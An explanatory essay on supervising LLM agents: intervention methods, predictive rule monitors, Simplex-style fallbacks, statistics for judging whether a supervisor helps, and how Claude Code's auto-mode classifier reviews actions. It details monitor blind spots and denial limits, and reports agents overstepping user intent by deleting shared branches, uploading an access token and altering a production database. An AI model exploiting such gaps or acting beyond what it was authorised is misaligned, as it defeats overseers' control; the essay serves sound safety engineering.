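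The paper illustrates the guidance with a question about a story on a dog-harness company's website. The agent was reading the company's blog page by page, with 82 pages to cover. The reviewer told it to search for the date of the story instead, and approved its behaviour at the next inefficiency alarm. The agent found a story with the right date. An unsupervised agent also paged through a blog and never found one, but it was on a different company's website, where a better search method probably wouldn't have helped. The comparison is weak evidence for the guidance.

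### What SupervisorAgent saved

The main test added SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, an open-source agent system, with GPT-4.1 as the model for both. On GAIA, average tokens per task, including the supervisor's own, fell by 29.7%, from 528,000 to 371,000. The success rate was 50.91% with and without supervision. The percentages for each difficulty level imply that the supervised system solved two fewer tasks at the middle level and two more at the hardest. Average time per task rose by 37%, from 234 to 321 seconds.

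Condensing the long outputs that agents read accounts for nearly half of the token saving and almost all of the delay. When the designers turned it off, the saving fell to 16.0% and the average time fell to 236 seconds.

The success rate fell to 47.9% without error correction and to 48.5% without guidance. The designers conclude that both are necessary for robustness, but these drops amount to five and four tasks out of 165 and could easily be due to chance. The results support SupervisorAgent as a way to reduce token use on GAIA, but provide little evidence about whether it rescues runs that would otherwise fail.

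Results on other benchmarks were also mixed. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, SupervisorAgent cut token use by 23.7% and the success rate barely changed. On a second programming set and a reading test, scores fell by a little over one point.

The designers then tried the 30 GAIA tasks that used the most tokens, ten from each level. Smolagent's token use on these tasks halved, and it solved 14 instead of 12. Some of the drop may be an artefact of selecting tasks by token use, because a task that happened to use unusually many tokens in one run will tend to use fewer in the next, with or without a supervisor.

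A comparison with AWorld, a more economical agent system, shows how much the saving depends on the baseline. On the same 30 tasks:

| AWorld version | Tasks solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 7 | 155,000 |
| AWorld's own checking agent | 9 | 354,000 |
| SupervisorAgent | 11 | 224,000 |

The paper reports a 36.5% reduction in token use relative to AWorld's own checking agent, but SupervisorAgent increased token use by 45% compared with AWorld without a supervisor. Solving four more tasks may justify that increase. A supervisor can save tokens only if the agent wastes them, and in an efficient system the supervisor's own reading is a larger share of the total.

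### Undoing a step or preventing it

Rolling back the coding agent's last edit is easy in a sandbox, but getting the agent to do something different next time is harder.

Suppose that from a given prefix, the agent makes a bad edit 80% of the time. If its attempts are independent, five attempts include at least one good edit with probability $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$. If the agent has a mistaken theory that leads to a bad edit 99% of the time, the probability is only about 0.05. Rolling back and retrying therefore works better for slips than for misconceptions. For a misconception, the supervisor should also change what the agent reads, perhaps by rolling back to before the theory first appeared or by adding the result of a test that contradicts it. In either case, the supervisor must be able to recognise a good edit, or it will undo that too.

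If the supervisor can see a bad step coming, it doesn't need a reversible environment. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested supervisors that predict when an agent is about to break a rule and intervene beforehand. Like ContrAgent, their system expresses rules in temporal logic and keeps track of the part of each rule that the agent still has to satisfy. In their example, the agent must at some point pick something up and later put it down. Once it has picked the object up, the rule shrinks:

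$$\Diamond(\text{pick up} \land \bigcirc \Diamond\, \text{put down}) \;\longrightarrow\; \Diamond\, \text{put down}.$$

Here $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\bigcirc$ means "from the next step". The supervisor can translate what is left into plain language and use it to remind the agent of the exact obligation it is about to neglect.

To predict violations, the supervisor has the model write $m$ possible continuations of the run and calculates what share of them break the rule within the next three steps:

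$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\text{continuation } j \text{ breaks the rule within three steps}].$$

It intervenes if $\hat{p}$ reaches a threshold. The agent hasn't carried out any of these steps, so there is nothing to undo. But the model writes each continuation without replies from the environment, so the forecast is less reliable when the agent's next step depends on what a tool returns.

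A small number of continuations can also miss a real risk. If an action has a 10% chance of leading to a violation, five continuations will all look safe 59% of the time. Using more would help, but even five continuations of three steps require the model to write fifteen imaginary steps for each real one.

Alamdari and colleagues compared three interventions with leaving the agent alone. In three simulated worlds, agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal or mixed paints to get a target colour. They received the rules at every step but still broke some of them. The first intervention had the model generate five possible outputs and used the one with the fewest predicted violations. The second added a reminder to the prompt. The third replaced the agent's output with one from a second copy of the same model, instructed only to enforce the rules. Each method had 40 independent runs.

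For every combination of model and world, at least one of the three interventions lowered the rate of violations, and none of the reductions came with a significant loss of task performance. A reduction in any single combination is weak evidence, because even if the interventions did nothing, random variation would make at least one of them look better than no intervention about three times in four. Reductions in every combination are better evidence, but a developer would still have to test all three interventions on the agent in question to know which to choose.

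Alamdari and colleagues also chose models capable enough to follow instructions but not so capable that violations were rare. A stronger agent would commit fewer violations that could be prevented, but the continuations would still use as many extra steps.

### Handlers for familiar kinds of trouble

Some problems recur often enough that a developer can write a procedure for each. For example, if the coding agent's tests need a database that is down, a script could restart it. The supervisor then has to work out which problem it is facing and whether it has enough information to act.

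In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (2019), Svegliato, Wray and colleagues developed a method for choosing an intervention and applied it to self-driving cars. The car has a main process that plans a route assuming the road is clear. It also has three exception handlers. One passes parked cars immediately, one cautiously passes vehicles that keep stopping and starting, and one waits for unpredictable obstacles, such as pedestrians, to move. For anything else, the car asks the driver to take over.

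The supervisor keeps a belief, which gives a probability to each kind of obstacle and to there being no obstacle at all. The belief determines which process gets control. The main process runs for a fixed time before the supervisor reconsiders, while a handler runs until it finishes. Each then returns a signal, for example that something is still blocking the road, and the supervisor updates its belief:

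$$b'(s') = \eta\, O(a, s', \omega) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s).$$

In this equation, $b(s)$ is the current probability of situation $s$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ turns situation $s$ into $s'$. $O(a,s',\omega)$ is the chance of receiving signal $\omega$ in the new situation, and $\eta$ scales the results so they add up to 1.

For the coding agent, suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.2 to the database being down. It could try to connect, which fails 95% of the time if the database is down and 5% of the time if it's running. After a failed connection, the probability rises to

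$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.83,$$

and the supervisor could reasonably run the restart script. After a successful connection, the probability falls to about 0.01, so the supervisor should look for another cause. The car can gather information in a similar way, by waiting or by edging forward to see whether the obstacle moves.

The supervisor needs only estimates of the resources a handler will use, how it is likely to change the situation, and which signals it will return. Leaving out the handler's inner workings keeps the problem small. Svegliato and colleagues calculate that a single model of route planning and obstacle handling, with 30 intersections and three types of obstacle, would require over a million states. Each additional type of obstacle would multiply that number by 40.

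In simulation, the car drove a route with 12 obstacles, three of each known type and three that it couldn't recognise. Without any way of handling obstacles, all 12 would have led to a collision or an endless wait. Svegliato and colleagues then allowed the car to ask the driver for help, and added the handlers one at a time:

| Available help | Share of time the car drove itself | Transfers to the driver | Time for the route |
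|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
| Driver and parked-car handler | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Also the stop-and-go handler | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| Also the unpredictable-obstacle handler | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

Each transfer that the car avoided saved about 16.7 seconds. A safe transfer of control takes 8 seconds, and the totals fit best if that applies in each direction, so nearly all of the saving came from avoiding handovers, and the handlers didn't have to drive better than a person. A handoff from the coding agent has a similar overhead, because a developer who takes over at step 40 first has to find out what the agent has tried.

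The number of transfers always equals the number of obstacles without a handler. The supervisor therefore seems never to have called the driver out of uncertainty about a familiar obstacle, so the experiment measures the benefit of handlers when diagnosis works. It provides little evidence about wrong diagnoses, which could be dangerous because a car that mistook a pedestrian for a parked car would try to pass immediately. Svegliato and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real road with a parked car, a slow car and a pedestrian, but they report no measurements from that test, and they leave handling several problems at once for future work.

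Software faults often occur together. The coding agent may have a wrong theory and a broken database at the same time. A supervisor that must settle on one explanation would fix only one of these problems before reconsidering.

Their design also assumes that the driver can deal with anything the handlers can't. That is reasonable for a car that can wait in the road until the driver takes over. When an agent hands off work at night, the person may not reply for hours, so the handoff must leave the work in a state where it can safely wait.

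### Switching while recovery is still possible

Control engineers have a stricter arrangement for systems that could cause an accident, called the Simplex architecture and associated with computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex controller that nobody has proved safe does the normal work, and a simpler, verified controller serves as a backup. A switch monitors the system and gives control to the backup while the backup can still bring the system to safety.

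The switch therefore can't wait until an accident looks likely. Suppose a delivery robot is moving towards a wall at 10 metres per second. Its verified controller only brakes, slowing the robot by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The switch checks the robot's position every 0.2 seconds. If the robot is 13 metres from the wall, braking now would leave 3 metres to spare. But before the next check, the unverified controller might accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. The robot would then cover about 2.1 metres, reach 10.6 metres per second and need another 11.2 metres to stop. It would hit the wall, so the switch has to trigger braking whenever the distance is below about 13.3 metres.

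More generally, let $R$ be the set of states from which the verified controller can reach safety. The unverified controller may keep control in state $s$ only if

$$\text{Next}(s) \subseteq R,$$

where $\text{Next}(s)$ contains every state it could bring about before the next check. This rule doesn't use the probability of failure at all. Most of the time the unverified controller would have turned away from the wall, and the switch will have interrupted it for nothing. Engineers accept these false alarms because braking is harmless and a crash isn't.

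Shielding applies the same idea to single actions in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. A shield uses a model of the environment to determine which actions keep the system safe, and blocks or replaces the others. The agent can still choose freely among the safe actions, so a shield usually restricts it less than a full switch does. ContrAgent does something similar when it blocks a refund above the authorized amount.

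Supervisors for language-model agents often copy this layout without the proof. Song, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, say their supervisor borrows shielding's separation between proposing an action and controlling it, "but not its formal guarantees".

A proof is hard to get because it requires a model of everything the agent might do before the next check. The robot's speed and acceleration have known limits, but a single command from a coding agent could delete a directory, start a program or send data to a server. Its effects depend on files and services the supervisor may not know about. One could restrict the agent to a short list of commands with known effects, but then it couldn't do much of the work people want from it.

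The supervisor also has to translate what happened into facts that a proof can use. Alamdari and colleagues prove that if every fact their monitor receives is correct, then once it reports a violation, no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule. A wrong fact can produce a wrong verdict, and in their tests, language models judged the facts correctly 77% to 79% of the time in the truck world and 87% to 99% of the time in the other two.

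Even with perfect information, a supervisor may have no fallback that can be verified. Braking works for the robot because standing still is safe. The task "repair the test suite" has no equivalent fallback, since a simple program that always repaired the suite would make the agent unnecessary. Alamdari and colleagues switch to a rule-enforcing model as their fallback, but it is another language model, and nobody has proved that its outputs follow the rules.

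Stopping the agent works well for the coding agent in a sandbox, because it leaves the developer where they started, with a broken test suite. Stopping is riskier if the agent is halfway through moving customer records between two databases, because some records may then exist in both places and others in neither.

Developers can sometimes build a safe state into the task. If the agent moves the records inside a database transaction, the changes become permanent only when the agent commits them, and the database can cancel them all before then. Until the commit, the supervisor can stop the agent without damaging the records, however strangely the agent behaves. The supervisor needs to be certain only once, when the agent is about to commit. The transaction doesn't cover anything outside the database, such as an email telling customers that the move is complete.

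## Testing whether a supervisor helps before relying on it

To find out whether a supervisor helps the coding agent, a developer can run the same repair tasks with the supervisor on and with it off, then compare the outcomes task by task. Suppose 100 tasks come out like this:

| | Fails with supervisor | Succeeds with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | 28 | 12 |
| **Succeeds without it** | 9 | 51 |

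The agent fails 40 tasks by itself, so its failure rate $p$ is 0.40. The supervisor rescues 12 of those 40, which is a recovery rate $r$ of 0.30. It also spoils 9 of the 60 tasks that the agent would have completed, a disruption rate $d$ of 0.15. Recoveries add $p \cdot r$ to the success rate and disruptions subtract $(1-p) \cdot d$, so

$$\Delta\text{Success} = p \cdot r - (1-p) \cdot d = 0.12 - 0.09 = 0.03.$$

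The change is positive when $p \cdot r > (1-p) \cdot d$. Collecting the terms in $p$ turns this into

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d},$$

which is 0.33 here. The agent fails more often than that, so the supervisor helps a little. If a new version of the agent failed only 25% of the tasks and the two rates stayed the same, the supervisor would lower the success rate by almost 4 points. A developer who upgrades the agent therefore has to test the supervisor again.

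The accuracy of the supervisor's alarms affects $r$ and $d$ but doesn't determine them. Suppose half of all runs would fail, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. The flagged runs make up half of all runs, and 5% of all runs are flagged but would have succeeded. If the supervisor restarts every flagged run and restarts never work, the success rate drops by 5 points. If restarts work 80% of the time, it rises by 35 points. Jain and Vedam (2026) give the same range in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* for a monitor that is right 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues similarly caution that LeBet's guarantees limit false alarms but don't cover how the intervention affects the run.

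### An accurate critic that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised and unsupervised runs for three agents. The critic was a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) trained on recorded steps to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, although the 1,372 samples came from only 21 tasks.

When the critic put the probability of failure above 0.6, the supervisor either rolled back the last action or let it stand and appended a warning. It could intervene at most three times per task. Vasudev and colleagues tried both interventions with raw and recalibrated scores, which makes four versions. Each cell below gives the agent's success rate without supervision and, in brackets, the range of changes across the four versions:

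| Agent | HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | GAIA (questions that need tools) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% (−7.3 to −2.3) | 18.9% (−10.0 to −4.4) | 5.8% (+1.1 to +2.8) |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% (−3.6 to 0.0) | 34.4% (−11.1 to −3.3) | 14.7% (−1.3 to +1.1) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% (−29.3 to −25.5) | 46.7% (−34.5 to −30.0) | 16.1% (−0.8 to +0.5) |

No version helped on HotPotQA or GAIA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld. The model failed 94% of those tasks by itself, so there were few successes that intervention could turn into failures.

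Almost all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. For example, Qwen-3-8B immediately identified the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic raised an alarm anyway, the agent started searching, the search triggered further alarms, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

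Vasudev and colleagues suggest forbidding interventions before step 2, which they estimate would recover 2 to 3 points on such tasks. This may not suit every task. On ALFWorld, allowing only late rollbacks left Qwen-3-8B with 4.3% success, compared with 5.8% without a supervisor.

The critic's skill at ranking runs made little difference once it could intervene. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B answered 57.0% of questions correctly without interventions, 51.0% with the critic's interventions, and 49.0% with equally frequent random ones.

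A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so $d$ would be 0 and the gain would be $p \cdot r$. Vasudev and colleagues put this maximum gain at 4.0 to 7.7 points for rollback on HotPotQA. They also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, but the best of these had an AUROC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's. They compared the larger critics only on prediction, without having them supervise an agent, so the argument that a better critic wouldn't help much depends on the maximum gain.

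The ceiling applies when the agent retries its last step. Handing off to a stronger model could give a much higher $r$, because the advantage of intervening depends on the intervention as well as on the run.

The ceiling also lets us work out how rollback affected MiniMax-M2.1. A gain of 4 points means that rollback rescued about 4 of every 36 failures. Since the success rate still fell by about 26 points, rollback must have turned about 30 of every 64 successes into failures. That gives $r \approx 0.11$, $d \approx 0.47$ and a threshold of 0.81, far above the agent's failure rate of 0.36.

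Another table in *The Intervention Paradox* is inconsistent with these results. It pools recoveries and disruptions from HotPotQA and GAIA. Its counts imply that supervision raised the success rate by 14 points for GLM-4.7 and 7 points for Qwen-3-8B, and left it unchanged for MiniMax-M2.1. The main results show no gain for any of the three models, so the table's recovery and disruption rates are unsafe to reuse.

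Tests on robots provide some independent evidence that the failure rate matters. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated robot monitors by the total cost of acting on their alarms. In the two main tests with capable robot controllers, no monitor demonstrably reduced this cost compared with never intervening. When the researchers chose each alarm threshold to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention raised no alarms on the test data. One monitor did reduce the cost in some tests with deliberately weakened controllers, and the reduction was largest where 34% of runs failed.

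### What a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a supervisor on, and using it only if $p$ exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, $p$ was 0.89, $r$ was 0.12 and $d$ was 0.56. The threshold is 0.56/0.68 = 0.82, so the supervisor passes, with an expected gain of

$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045,$$

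or 4.5 points.

At an 11% success rate, fifty tasks produce only five or six successes, which is very few for estimating $d$. Vasudev and colleagues don't state how many runs they pooled, but their percentages all fit 150 pairs, or three runs of each task. If so, the agent succeeded 16 times without supervision, and the supervisor spoiled 9 of those successes and rescued 16 of the 134 failures.

The estimate of $d$ is nine out of 16, or 56%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 77%. Over that range the threshold runs from 0.74 to 0.87, which is still below 0.89. But $r$ could be as low as 7.5%, and with $d$ at 77% the threshold would then be 0.91 and the supervisor would fail the test. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because three runs of one task give less information than runs of three separate tasks.

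A simpler check uses only the runs whose outcome changed. If the supervisor had no effect on the success rate, recoveries and disruptions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time. A split at least as uneven as the 13 to 3 that Zhao and colleagues found on banking tasks would occur only about 2% of the time. A developer would need around 600 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain the size of the pilot's.

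In the pilot, $p \cdot r - (1-p) \cdot d$ equals recoveries minus disruptions, divided by the number of runs, which is 7/150, or 4.7 percentage points. The "predicted" 4.5 is the same number with rounding errors, so the formula adds no predictive power here. The prediction comes from assuming that $r$ and $d$ will be the same on new tasks.

In the full test, Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the 202 tasks. At that failure rate, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points using the pilot's $r$ and $d$. According to the tables, rollback gained only 2.1 points with raw scores and 1.1 with recalibrated ones. The pilot therefore correctly indicated that rollback would help, but greatly overestimated how much. *The Intervention Paradox* reports a 4.7-point gain for the full test in its text, but that figure is from the pilot.

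Even the direction of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The 2.8-point gain from appended warnings with raw scores has a one-sided p-value of 0.014. If that value is uncorrected, as the paper's reporting rules suggest, correcting for the four versions raises it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as directional evidence rather than a precise estimate.

A small pilot should be allowed to end inconclusively. Jain and Vedam built an audit that estimates the success rates of continuing and restarting, with an interval around each, and recommends neither action if the intervals don't show which is better. They applied it to 130 runs of coding agents on selected bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. For one model, restarting seemed to gain 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from one failed run on one task. For a second model, restarting lost 42.29 points. The intervals were wide because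 they covered 103 comparisons at once, so the audit recommended neither action in any comparison.

### Outcomes that change without a supervisor

Suppose an agent succeeds at random half the time, and its supervisor never does anything. In a first run of 100 tasks without the supervisor, the agent fails about 50. In a second run with the supervisor, it succeeds on about 25 of those and fails about 25 of the tasks it completed before. The developer would record $r = d = 0.5$, as if the supervisor had fixed half of the failures and caused half of the successful tasks to fail.

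The same thing happens in a milder form with any agent whose results vary. If $r_0$ and $d_0$ are the rates for two unsupervised runs, the average change in success is zero, so

$$p \cdot r_0 = (1-p) \cdot d_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d_0}{r_0+d_0} = p.$$

A useless supervisor therefore has a threshold equal to the agent's failure rate, but in a small pilot its measured threshold may fall above or below that rate by chance.

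An agent's results can vary enough between runs to affect such a test. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used 60,000 runs, found that success rates measured with one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. The differences persisted at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word.

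The remedy is to run every task a second time without the supervisor and subtract what changes anyway. Vasudev and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their results allow a rough version for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA. They calculated that choosing the better of two runs would raise its success rate by 11 points. If both of those runs were unsupervised, a plain rerun rescues about 11 of every 43 failures and spoils about 11 of every 57 successes:

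| Second run | Recovery rate | Disruption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised (estimated) | 26% | 19% |
| Supervised (one set of 100 runs) | 17% | 19% |

On these numbers, supervision spoiled no more good runs than a rerun would have, and it rescued fewer bad ones. Neither rate is precise, because the supervised set had only 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. Still, the 19% disruption rate does not seem to be damage done by the critic, since it also appears without one. For MiniMax-M2.1, the same estimate gives a disruption rate of 17% without supervision. Supervision raised it to about 47%, so it caused most of that model's disruptions.

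A perfect critic with rollback would have gained 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, while running the task twice and always keeping the better answer would have gained 11. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend doing several complete runs and choosing between them when disruptions outweigh recoveries. That still requires a way to choose, and in their exploratory tests the critic picked the right run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B.

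Prefix branching removes much of the noise. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it on runs in which an ALFWorld agent had seen an outdated observation. In one branch the agent continued, and in the other the system queried the environment again and added the current observation to the agent's history. The agent always chose its most likely next word, so any difference between the branches had to come from the intervention.

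With outdated observations, the intervention rescued 17 of 106 tasks and spoiled 10. With correct ones, it rescued 2 and spoiled 6. The averages alone, a gain of 6.6 points and a loss of 3.8, would hide how many runs changed in each direction.

Even a clean comparison like this doesn't show why the intervention worked. In a separate set of tasks, ten runs that would otherwise have failed succeeded with the new observation, but eight of those also succeeded when the system made the query and hid the result. The extra step alone may have been enough to change what the agent did. A test of a supervisor should therefore include a placebo, such as an empty message or the same number of warnings at other moments.

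Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, describe a test of the second kind. A system called Outcome Monitors improved agents' results by warning them about faults and giving them recovery advice. Moving the same number of warnings to other points in the runs made no detectable difference (0.88 points, with an interval from −4.39 to 6.14). The detectable gain came from the recovery advice, so a developer would do better to improve the advice than the timing. Such checks are still uncommon. Of the 33 comparisons of completed tasks in Zhang and Chang's review, only 14 included any uncertainty estimate for the difference itself.

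### When a lower success rate is worth it

The two-by-two table counts every failure equally. If a coding agent leaves the tests broken, the run counts as one failure whether or not the agent also deletes the customer database. If the agent repairs the tests but deletes the database, the run may even count as a success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), which is about measuring success rates properly, acknowledges that doing so doesn't replace evaluating how severe the failures are.

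Let a successful repair be worth 1 and an ordinary failure 0, and let each severe accident subtract $L$. If accidents happen in a share $h_0$ of runs without the supervisor and $h_1$ with it, the supervisor is worthwhile when

$$\Delta\text{Success} + L\,(h_0 - h_1) > 0.$$

Suppose the supervisor lowers the success rate by 3 points, but cuts accidents from 4 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 1,000. Per 1,000 runs:

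| Loss from one accident, in repairs | Repairs lost | Value of accidents prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −30 | +6 | −24 |
| 10 | −30 | +30 | 0 |
| 500 | −30 | +1,500 | +1,470 |

This supervisor is clearly worth using if an accident means permanently losing customer data, but not if it means spending an hour restoring files from a backup. A test that measured only success would have led the developer to reject it even in the first case. Even a supervisor that lowered success by 26 points, as MiniMax-M2.1's did, would be worth using if it prevented the same three accidents and each was as bad as about 90 failed repairs.

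Severity can also count against a supervisor. Stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records could itself cause an accident, so $h_1$ has to include any that the supervisor causes. Xiao, Wang and colleagues allow for a milder version of this with a harm penalty $\lambda$. Their decision rule estimates the chance of success without the intervention, $q_0$, and with it, $q_1$, then scores the intervention as

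$$(1-q_0)\,q_1 - \lambda\, q_0\,(1-q_1).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is just $q_1 - q_0$. They used $\lambda = 2$, which makes the rule more reluctant to disturb a run that is going well. In 300 test runs it rescued 11 and spoiled 2, while a simpler alarm that intervened about equally often rescued 6 and spoiled none. Their rule comes out ahead if a spoiled run counts the same as a rescued one, but falls behind if it counts more than 2.5 times as much. (With only two spoiled runs, that figure is very rough.)

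A pilot can't measure the rate of rare accidents. If they occur in 4 runs out of 1,000, there is an 82% chance that 50 unsupervised runs will include none, and 50 runs without an accident would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. So the developer has to create the dangerous situations on purpose.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that use tools, includes a format for testing whether an intervention helps. Each test starts from a recording of the agent's run up to just before an unsafe action, then tries an alternative, such as asking for approval, narrowing what the agent may touch, or blocking the action. The results include safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion and over-refusal. Separating over-refusal from correct refusal keeps a supervisor from looking good merely because it blocks everything.

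For the coding agent, suppose that accidents happen in 80% of the staged situations without the supervisor and in 20% with it. If we estimate from the agent's logs that such situations arise in one run out of 200, the accident rates per run are $0.8/200 = 0.004$ without the supervisor and $0.2/200 = 0.001$ with it, the same as in the example above. The estimate of one in 200 is the least certain of these figures. If the true frequency were one in 2,000, an accident would have to be as bad as 100 failed repairs, rather than 10, for the supervisor to be worth its 3 points. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes shared databases of agent failures, modelled on aviation's, that record the severity and conditions of each failure. Such records would help with this estimate, especially if they also counted how often the same conditions led to no harm.

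Developers can keep testing how a supervisor handles ordinary failures after deployment. In *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026), a supervisor compares the success rate of runs in which each of its rules intervened with that of a control group, by default after every 50 runs. It loosens rules that seem to hurt and tightens those that seem to help. The comparison is fair only if the supervisor chooses at random which alarms to ignore, because runs that trigger a rule are probably in more trouble than the rest. Ignoring an alarm at random is acceptable when the worst result is another wasted edit to the same file, but not when the agent is about to delete a live database, so developers must keep using staged tests for alarms of that kind.

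## Approving an agent's actions one at a time in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks a person for approval before most commands and file changes. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews the riskier actions instead. It blocks those that look dangerous and that the user hasn't authorized, such as deleting a live database.

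Users accepted 93% of the prompts in manual mode, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). People who approve prompts all day gradually stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, but then they had to configure each new capability. They could also turn the checks off. Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes includes deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls these actions overeager because the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

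Auto mode began as a research preview. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

Suppose that at step 41 the coding agent gives up on its file, decides that the test database is corrupt, and proposes a command that deletes the database and creates a new one. Claude Code runs each proposed action through a series of checks in a fixed order, and the first check that applies determines the outcome.

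Reading files and searching code can't change anything, so these actions normally go ahead immediately. Actions that match the user's own permission rules, such as a rule that always allows one particular test command, normally do too. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

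Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review. Reviewing each one would slow down routine coding, and a developer can inspect the changes later through version control, which records every version of the code. All forty of the coding agent's edits would have passed at this point. Auto mode checks only whether an action is authorized, so it would not have detected that the agent was stuck.

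The database command does reach the classifier, as do most other shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier first makes a fast pass, in which it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If it outputs no, the command runs. If it outputs yes, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the two passes, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

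In the reasoned check, the classifier compares the action with a list of block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, if the user only asked the agent to repair a test suite, the classifier should block a command that deletes a database.

The user can clear most blocks, but only by giving specific permission. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* gives the example of a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't clear the block, because the message doesn't name the branch. For a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

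The run continues after a block. In place of the command's result, the agent receives the denial, along with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. By November 2026, the reason in most sessions was only the name of the matching rule. The coding agent might then create a temporary database under a new name and leave the old one alone.

Auto mode intervenes mostly by refusing actions, but after 3 denials in a row, or 20 in one session, it pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The limit guards against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, since each attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. If the classifier missed each dangerous action with probability 0.17, the rate Anthropic measured, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% in three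 attempts and 98% in 20. The true figures are probably lower, because repeated attempts resemble each other.

In March, Claude Code ended a run that reached the limit if there was no person to return to. By November, it instead refused the action and let the agent keep working, so the limit no longer caps the number of attempts in these runs.

An agent can also delegate part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. The first agent writes the subagent's instructions, but they look to the classifier like messages from a user, so everything in them seems authorized. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the delegated task before the subagent starts. The classifier also reviews the subagent's whole list of actions at the end, in case something the subagent read has misled it, but if it flags a problem then, Claude Code only adds a warning to the subagent's report. Claude Code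 does not review the main agent's whole trajectory in this way.

### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the exact commands and their arguments. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the tool results.

Claude Code removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't use them to cause a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that a database is definitely its own, and a classifier that read this could treat the claim as true.

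Tool results are also dangerous because attackers can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read, which is known as prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address. The classifier never reads the file, so the file can't influence it, and it can still detect that the agent is about to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned. To protect the agent, which does read the file, a separate probe scans incoming text and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

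Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback of this design is that the classifier often can't determine what a name in a command refers to. If the user never mentioned job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. Similarly, a command that deletes a database called "test_2" looks the same to the classifier whether the database is a scratch copy or one the whole team uses. The agent may have received a query result that shows which it is, but the classifier doesn't have that result.

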